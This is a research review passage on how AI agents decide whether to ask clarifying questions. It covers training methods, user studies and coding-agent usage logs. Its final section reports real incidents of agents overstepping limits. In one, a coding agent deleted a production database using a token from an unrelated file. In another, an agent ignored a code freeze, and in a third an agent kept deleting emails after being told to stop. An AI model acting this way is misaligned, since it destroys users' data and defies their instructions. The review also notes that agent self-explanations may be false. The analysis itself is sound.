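Other researchers train the model itself to decide how to handle an unclear instruction. CollabLLM, a 2025 method by Wu and colleagues, bases the reward for a response partly on the turns that follow it. This addresses the fault that Herlihy and colleagues identified in training on the next response alone. Zhang, Knox and Choi took a similar approach when they built labels from simulated replies.

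*CLEAT* adapted CollabLLM to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested it on IN3, the set of vague and clear tasks that includes the yoga class. The trained model decided correctly whether to ask on 67.9% of tasks, compared with 65.7% for the untrained model, but scores varied from run to run by more than this 2.2-point difference. The adaptation used a fixed set of preference pairs, so the result may understate what the original method can do.

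A reward for the outcome has another weakness, which is that the conversation might have gone just as well without the question. CIGAsk, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, deals with this by measuring how much the user's reply helped. In its main example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward (past losses that can reduce future tax), and the table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. After the model asks a question and gets a reply, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the reply and once with the reply deleted:

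gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

Suppose the frozen copy gives the correct figure a probability of 20% without the user's reply. If the model's question is "Which period are you asking about?" and the user answers 2019, the probability might rise to 60%. The log probability then rises by log 3, or about 1.1, and the method multiplies this gain by 0.3 to give a reward of 0.33. If the question is "Could you provide more context?", the user may only repeat the request, which leaves the probability at 20% and the reward at zero.

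This reward teaches the model what to ask, but it has no effect in a conversation where the model never asks. CIGAsk therefore adds a second reward based on a label that says whether the request is ambiguous:

| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The model also gets up to 1 point for the accuracy of its final answer. In the example, asking about the year and then answering correctly gets 1 + 0.33 + 0.3 = 1.63, before the training procedure rescales the parts of the score. A correct guess gets only 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and a wrong guess gets −0.3.

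The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. They removed parts of the reward to measure what each contributed.

| Rewards used in training | F1 of final answers | Asked on ambiguous questions | Asked on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Final answer and gain from the reply | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
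| Final answer and ambiguity label | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The ambiguity label accounts for most of the increase in clarifying questions. Before this stage, the researchers had trained the model to imitate about 1,300 example conversations that included clarifying questions, but it never asked one in the test.

Using a frozen copy of the model to score the questions also improved results. When the model in training scored its own questions, it asked a clarifying question for only 23.3% of ambiguous requests and its F1 fell to 0.607. The researchers attribute this to the scoring standard shifting as the model changes.

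The 26% rate on clear questions leads to many unnecessary clarifying questions because only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask for clarification on 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so three in five of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. The reward encourages this because asking scores 0.6 more than not asking when a request is ambiguous, but only 0.3 less when it is clear. Taken alone, this part of the reward favours asking whenever the chance of ambiguity exceeds one in three, no matter how serious a mistake would be.

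The rate also depends on the starting model. With the same rewards, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters asked a clarifying question on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and 3.1% of clear ones, so about one in six of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. Each of these results comes from a single training run, and the researchers don't explain the difference between the models.

Evidence that the skill transfers to new tasks is limited. The researchers reused the method on two other datasets, but they trained a new model on each. They also tested the PACIFIC model on questions from two datasets it had not trained on. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of TriviaQA's questions and 9.4% of NQ Open's, and it answered about as accurately as before when it had to answer directly. The researchers present these low rates as evidence that the model doesn't ask too much, but it may have missed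 most of the ambiguity in NQ Open. AmbigQA's questions come from the same Google searches as NQ Open's, and annotators found several answers for about half of them.

Training took about 22 hours on eight H100 processors, which is modest by commercial standards. The data requirement is harder to meet, since every training question needs a correct answer and a label for ambiguity. The model therefore learns the annotators' idea of what counts as unclear, including their mistakes. The researchers suggest estimating ambiguity from how much a model's own answers vary, but that would again make it hard to tell an unclear question from one the model can't answer.

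### Comparing a question with going ahead

*CLEAT* compares what happens when the agent asks a particular question with what happens when it carries on as it otherwise would. This comparison needs no label for ambiguity. In the researchers' example, a travel agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive could settle the choice, while asking which airline the user prefers would reveal a real preference but wouldn't help the agent choose a flight.

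The value of asking about a piece of information *z*, given the conversation so far *h*, is

*g*(*h*, *z*) = *Q*(*h*, *z*) − *V*(*h*)

*Q* is the expected result if the agent asks about *z* and then continues, and *V* is the expected result if it continues without being made to ask. The agent may still ask its own questions in the second case, so *g* measures only what the extra question adds. This measure is close to the value of information, except that it assumes the actual, imperfect agent, rather than a perfect decision-maker, will use the answer.

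To estimate *g*, the researchers run a simulated conversation forward five times from the same point. Usually the agent continues without asking a question in two runs, asks the most promising question in two, and asks a different question in one. If the agent scores 0.4 and 0.6 without asking and 0.7 and 0.9 after asking about the arrival time, that question is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If it scores 0.5 after asking about the airline, that question is worth nothing. A small additional network, the controller, learns to predict these differences. When the agent is in use, the controller has it ask the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero.

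During training, asking a question becomes more useful as the agent gets better at using replies, and less useful as it gets better at finding its own way. When the researchers stopped updating the controller while the agent kept learning, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests.

They also tried choosing questions by how much the replies revealed about the user's goal. This did worse than choosing by value in all six tests, and the score on simulated airline service fell from 35.0% to 23.3%. One possible reason is that asking and acting shared a limit on turns, so informative questions left fewer turns for the task.

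The trained agent decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of IN3's tasks, 16 percentage points more than the researchers' version of CollabLLM. An agent that always asked would probably score even higher, because nearly all the tasks are vague. The researchers don't report a separate rate of unnecessary questions.

The measure of success also does little to discourage questions. It sets the penalty for asking to zero wherever a benchmark doesn't specify one, so in those tests the controller will interrupt the user for any predicted improvement, however small. A company could subtract a realistic penalty from the results before training, and the same method would then teach the controller to ask less often.

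Asking at the right time didn't mean the agent found everything it needed. On IN3, it resolved 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance. On AskMind, a set of problems from which researchers had removed information, it recovered every missing point in only 34.9% of cases, compared with 24.2% for the untrained model. A fixed model proposes up to six pieces of information to ask about, which limits the agent because the controller can't choose anything outside that list.

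CLEAT transferred better than CIGAsk, at least between simulated games. The researchers trained the agent on a travel task and a puzzle, then tested it on two other interactive tasks without further training. In a guessing game, it scored 57.7%, compared with 49.1% for the untrained model and 54.9% for the best alternative.

This kind of training doesn't replace general ability. A 14-billion-parameter model without this training beat the trained 4-billion-parameter model on three of ten tests, including the puzzle, where it scored 50.3% and the smaller model scored 29.8%.

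A full CLEAT training run needs about 10,000 simulated continuations. It also needs to return repeatedly to the same point with the same user goal, which is possible in a simulation but not with a real customer. CLEAT therefore needs simulated users. It also needs tasks whose results a program or another model can score, but it does not need ambiguity labels.

### Giving several answers instead of asking

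To train their model to list readings with their answers, Saparina and Lapata needed only a list of correct answers for each question, with no clarifying questions or written interpretations. The reward depends on whether the list contains one answer or several:

- For an ambiguous question, the reward is the share of the recorded answers that the model finds (recall).
- For a clear question, it is the share of the model's answers that are correct (precision).

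A request for horror films and thrillers with a $20 million budget has two readings. A model that returns one correct query scores 0.5, and a model that returns both scores 1. Adding a third, incorrect query doesn't lower the score, because recall doesn't count wrong answers. On a clear question, a correct answer with two unnecessary alternatives scores only a third of a point. The model therefore learns only from the clear examples to avoid unnecessary queries. This helps explain why the balance between clear and ambiguous examples had such a large effect in Saparina and Lapata's training experiments.

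Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model that was told to consider several readings found every reading for only 3.8% of Ambrosia's ambiguous database requests. After training, it found every reading for 74.1%. A 235-billion-parameter version without this training reached 18.3%. Even a large model that has the necessary knowledge may not list the readings when a prompt tells it to.

The researchers also trained a model to imitate correct outputs. It found every reading for 58.8% of the ambiguous requests in Ambrosia but only 9.1% of those in AmbiQT, which uses more complex databases. The model trained with rewards found every reading for 49.1% of the AmbiQT requests. Neither model had trained on AmbiQT, so this result is the best evidence here that a model can apply the skill to new data, although both sets consist of database requests and share some types of ambiguity.

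The method helps a user only if each stated interpretation explains its answer. Three people checked 172 pairs of interpretations and answers, and on average they judged about nine in ten compatible. The failures included interpretations that just repeated the question and queries that didn't match their interpretation. In conversational questions, the model sometimes wrote "The question is ambiguous" and answered "Unknown", apparently because some training examples accepted "Unknown" as correct.

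Saparina and Lapata also compared their model with ACT, a method that trains a model to ask clarifying questions. On Abg-CoQA, the set of questions about a passage, their model's answers were closer to the recorded ones (83.0 versus 75.1 on a measure of similarity in meaning). This doesn't establish that listing answers works better than asking, because the two methods used different underlying models.

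Giving several answers instead of asking a clarifying question also makes the user read more. Nearly half of the model's answers to ambiguous questions in Abg-CoQA matched no recorded answer. The researchers argue that when safety matters, extra interpretations are better than a mistake the user isn't alerted to. That is reasonable for someone comparing two database queries, but less so for someone who asked a clear question and must then work out which of three answers to believe.

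### Separating questions from the work

*Ask or Assume* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tests a system in which one part detects missing information and another writes the code. It resolved 69.40% of underspecified coding tasks. That rate depends on both the quality of the system's questions and programming skill, and it doesn't show how many questions were unnecessary.

*CONTRA* (2026) collects many possible questions about a programming request and keeps only those whose answers would change how the program behaves. This filter is a practical version of the distinction in Ask2Decide between facts that affect a plan and facts that only look important. Collecting many questions reduces the chance of missing a gap in the request, and filtering them limits how often the user is interrupted.

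The researchers compared CONTRA with Ask or Assume and two other methods on ClarifyCodeBench, a test of clarifying questions in programming, and allowed each method up to five questions. Ask or Assume lets the model judge whether to ask, and it often missed necessary questions. CONTRA had the highest F1 with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It didn't win simply by asking more, because F1 falls when a method asks unnecessary questions as well as when it misses necessary ones. CONTRA also did better than the coding tools Claude Code and OpenHands when they used the same model.

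These results cover only one programming benchmark. Programming suits the method because the system can reason about whether the user's answer would change the program's behaviour. The same filter would be harder to apply to a request for a summary or a holiday plan, where almost any answer changes the result a little and only the user can judge whether the change matters.

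## Real use: user studies, usage logs and reported failures

Most of the experiments so far used simulated users. Studies with real people show how they react to questions. Usage logs show what happens when people work on their own tasks, though not what they meant by their instructions. Incident reports describe the worst failures in detail but don't show how common they are.

### Do people want to be asked?

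People mostly like good clarifying questions. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which such questions helped people compare options and left them more satisfied. In web search, good questions encouraged people to explore further and improved their results, while poor ones hindered them. Another study found that questions increased trust in a conversational system but took more mental effort.

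These studies mostly measured the quality of the answer or the user's opinion of it. Zheng and colleagues also measured how carefully people checked the answer. They asked 180 people to each make three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a night in New York, with an assistant's help. Each decision had three fixed requirements, and each requirement had a related preference that the instructions left open. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

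Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before they saw the assistant's answer, and the other half saw the answer straight away. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance. Two of the three that each person saw broke one requirement but still respected any preference the person had stated. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock themselves might be offered one they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive.

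| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people more willing to accept any answer, so they accepted more faulty ones. People didn't become worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones, since the difference in acceptance rates between the two was about the same in both groups (22 and 24 points).

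People who had answered questions were more likely to miss an error in a part of the decision they had been asked about. They accepted 60% of answers with an error there, compared with 43% with an error elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that after answering a question about installation, people feel that everything about installation is settled, including the deadline, which they weren't asked about.

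Another explanation is that people liked those parts better because the answers matched their stated preferences. When the assistant didn't ask about a preference, the researchers chose one at random. Some people who weren't asked therefore probably rejected correct answers that didn't suit them, which also affects the comparison between the two groups. People requested changes based on preference for 19% of answers without questions and 11% of answers with them. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more suitable answer, but a real assistant's questions would usually have both effects.

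The questions were also better than many that people get in practice. The researchers chose each from three candidates, and participants rated them about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. Participants had nothing to lose if the lock arrived late, so people spending their own money might check more carefully.

User satisfaction is an incomplete measure of a question's value. Developers who trained a model on satisfaction ratings from conversations like these would reward it for asking, but might not notice that more errors were getting through. Zheng and colleagues recommend that the system itself check the parts of an answer it asked about, since users are likely to check them less.

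### How people handle unclear instructions from others

People often guess when someone gives them an ambiguous instruction. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 recorded conversations between pairs of people building structures in Minecraft. One person, the architect, could see the target structure and gave instructions to the builder, who placed the coloured blocks.

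The researchers examined 40 phrases that could refer to more than one thing, such as "the red end" when it could mean either end. They found only one case in which a builder's later question came close to addressing such a phrase. Otherwise, builders made an assumption and carried on.

In the conversations, builders asked 182 clarifying questions, often about a missing detail such as the colour or direction of the blocks. They also asked for confirmation 218 times, many times after acting, with questions such as "like that?" In this task, people tended to ask about missing information but guess at ambiguous references and check afterwards.

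Guessing makes sense in this setting. Many of the ambiguous phrases were harmless, since a builder who hears "that's perfect" doesn't need to know exactly what "that" refers to. A misplaced block is easy to remove, and the architect is watching. But guessing sometimes wasted effort. One builder misunderstood "the previous one" and had to redo the work, whereas a model given the same conversation asked which of two places the architect meant.

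The models asked about ambiguous references more often than people did, but the numbers are very small. Of 16 ambiguous phrases about the structure itself, the human builders asked about none and Llama 3.3 70B asked about five. The model was instructed that it "MUST include a question" if anything was potentially unclear, and the human builders may have had no such rule. Madge and colleagues didn't test whether the model's questions would have saved time.

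Human behaviour is therefore a doubtful standard for training data unless the model's mistakes would be about as serious as the humans' were. A model that learned from these builders would act on a guess about which block the user meant and then check. That works for blocks, but a model that deletes the wrong database may not be able to restore it.

### Clarification in chat logs

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* looked for clarification in conversations with ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Assistants clarified in about 2% of their turns and users in 6% of theirs, which the paper summarises as models being three times less likely than humans to clarify. But this compares assistants with users, who have a different role in the conversation. In MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person played the assistant, the assistant also clarified in only 2% of turns.

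The tasks in MultiWOZ were different, and the automatic labels for clarification were unreliable, so equal rates don't prove that models ask often enough. Users' later behavior is better evidence of a problem. Rewordings and corrections made up about 23% of users' turns with a model, compared with 7% when a person played the assistant. Among people with several ChatGPT conversations, 10.7% of conversations repeated or corrected a request made in another conversation in the previous half hour.

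The models tended to say more instead of asking clarifying questions. They gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for people playing the assistant.

Misunderstandings also tended to recur within a conversation. In the ChatGPT conversations, 12% of first user turns showed signs of a misunderstanding, compared with 30% of turns that followed a turn with such signs. An early clarifying question might prevent some of these repeats, but the logs can't show how many, because some requests are difficult however the conversation starts and some users are harder to satisfy.

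The researchers used the same logs to build RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening requests. They trained a small model to predict from a request alone whether the user would later correct, clarify or follow up, then kept the requests it had predicted correctly. Existing models asked the right kind of question in only 2.2% of cases where one was supposed to help, and correctly asked none in 96% of cases where none was needed.

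This data-side measure uses users' reactions, so no annotator has to imagine what a user might have meant. But users can object for reasons other than being misunderstood. One test item is a request to predict a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion. The request is clear enough that asking which match the user meant wouldn't have helped. The user may have been unhappy that the model lacked current information.

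Llama 3.1 8B scored 54% on RIFTS when a similar predictor signalled whether it should ask a question, while the models without this help averaged 23%. The comparison favours the predictor because the researchers built the test using the same method. Still, the result shows that even small models can ask questions when an external signal prompts them.

### Clarification in coding logs

Clarification appears to be much more common in the logs of coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it.

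A separate analysis of 500,000 completed turns grouped the common reasons for stopping. Only some had to do with unclear instructions.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | Was the instruction unclear? |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | Sometimes, if the user cared about the method but hadn't chosen one |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Usually not |
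| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Yes |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | It lacked an input, though users may prefer not to put a password in an instruction |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Not necessarily |

The last column is an interpretation of Anthropic's categories. About one stop in eight dealt with an unclear instruction under a narrow definition, or nearly half if every choice of approach also counts. The figures don't show how often Claude received an unclear instruction and carried on without asking.

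The most common reason users interrupted Claude, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. In some of these cases, Claude could probably have asked for the information first.

Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features may also affect the results, including Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before changing anything. Claude classified task complexity and the reasons for stopping, and privacy restrictions prevented the researchers from checking the conversations by hand. If Claude rated some tasks as complex partly because they involved many questions, the relationship between complexity and asking would be partly circular.

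*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent collection of logs, gives a less favourable impression. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them, with about 69% of the data coming from Claude Code. It reports that agents "rarely stop to ask users for clarification". Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in other ways, such as correcting the agent or reporting a failure, in 45.7%.

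The two accounts can be reconciled. If users interrupt in about 5% of turns, an agent can ask questions more often than that and still ask rarely. Anthropic compares questions with interruptions, while most of the objections in SWE-chat came after the agent had finished a turn. The users also differ, since people who publish their coding sessions are early adopters and may be unusually demanding.

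Most disagreements between developers and coding agents don't come from unclear instructions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find 16,118 disagreements in 20,574 coding sessions, some of which came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38% of the disagreements and misread what the developer wanted in 27%. The paper traced 44% of these misreadings to an underspecified instruction. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate numbered pages, and got a page that kept loading more items as the user scrolled.

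Multiplying the last two figures gives about 12% of all disagreements. The true share is uncertain, because the language model that assigned the causes matched expert labels only 72% of the time. The logs also omit cases where the developer fixed the code without complaining. Still, developers complained much more often about agents ignoring explicit constraints than about agents misreading underspecified requests. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers told them not to, and training them to ask more could make this worse.

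### Why logs show asking and tests show guessing

In controlled tests, agents often guess when an instruction is unclear. Usage logs can't be used to refute this, because they count questions and interruptions across all turns, not just those with unclear instructions. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 turns begin with an instruction that lacks something important. The agent asks a question in 30 of those turns and in 50 of the other 900, and users interrupt it in 50 turns. A log study would find 80 questions and 50 interruptions, so the agent asks more often than users interrupt. A test of only the 100 unclear instructions would find that the same agent fails to ask 70% of the time.

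Researchers who build a test usually remove a detail that affects the score, whereas people in ordinary use can also supply details as they go. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that users make about 70% of the planning decisions in an interactive session, such as what to do and what counts as finished, while Claude makes about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A typical session has about four exchanges, so a user who left out part of the goal can add it in the next message.

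The user is also often nearby. In the earlier Anthropic study, half of Claude Code's turns lasted 45 seconds or less. With the user nearby, a question causes little delay, but a wrong guess may also do little harm because the user soon notices it. Neither study covers sessions in which the agent runs without a person, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of use. These sessions most closely resemble tests in which nobody can reply.

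By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, which lets the user stop a wrong guess even if the model never asks what they meant. Ji and colleagues turned such confirmations off in UnderSpecBench, so every wrong guess took effect.

Real users turn them off too, or stop paying attention. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to watch and correct the agent instead of approving its actions in advance.

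Harnesses add to the difference. An interactive product makes it easy for the model to ask and the user to reply, whereas some tests have no user and others, like Ask2Decide, have a simulated user who answers only specific questions. Most of the coding logs also come from Claude models, which Anthropic trains to ask when a task is ambiguous, while the tests include models that rarely ask.

Most real actions are less dangerous than those in UnderSpecBench. Anthropic's classifier labeled only 0.8% of agent actions on the company's public API as irreversible. An agent could therefore guess badly about deletions and still look careful on average across all its work.

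### When an agent does serious damage

The mistakes that people report are the rare, irreversible ones. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that some login details didn't match.

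To fix this, the agent deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It used an access token, a kind of password for software, that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the holder to delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and erased live customer data along with the volume's backups.

Ji and colleagues use this case as an example of an underspecified instruction, because the user meant the staging environment and the instruction didn't enforce that limit. The published accounts only partly support this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway says the agent "wasn't told to delete a database" and chose deletion as a step towards fixing something else. The user's request wasn't ambiguous between deleting the database and keeping it.

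According to the explanation it wrote afterwards, the agent silently assumed that deleting the volume would affect only staging. This was an assumption about how Railway's system worked, and the agent could have checked it in the documentation. But the explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model asked to explain a mistake can give a plausible but false account.

The rules also had a gap. The agent quoted an instruction not to run destructive "git commands" unless the user explicitly asked. This didn't literally cover deleting a volume at Railway, because Git is a tool for managing versions of code. A careful person would have understood that the rule still applied, but a broader one would have been clearer.

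Limiting what the agent could do would have been more reliable than a better rule or a better question. A token restricted to web addresses couldn't have deleted the volume, whatever the agent assumed. Railway says narrower tokens existed but its product didn't make the choice obvious. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted in the way he needed. Railway later recovered the data and changed its API to delay deletions by 48 hours and let users undo them, as its website already did.

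In other incidents, the instruction was clear and the agent disregarded it. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a database with records on more than 1,200 executives, according to Fortune (2025). The user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on changes, and the agent also had instructions not to proceed without human approval. These instructions left no ambiguity for a clarifying question to resolve. Replit could have prevented the deletion by making the freeze a technical restriction instead of relying on the agent to obey it.

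An agent can also lose an instruction while it is working. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. Willison quotes her as adding, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent kept deleting them after she repeatedly told it to stop.

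Yue says her inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more, and that her instruction to wait was lost in the process. The same request had worked on a smaller test inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already removed all the standing instructions she could find to "be proactive", but thought she might have missed one.

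If Yue is right about the cause, her request was clear when she made it, but the harness later lost part of it. Better wording wouldn't have prevented that, and a model trained to detect missing information might not have caught the omission, because a request to sort out an inbox still makes sense without the instruction to wait. The harness could have kept that instruction outside the text it shortened, or blocked deletions until Yue approved them.
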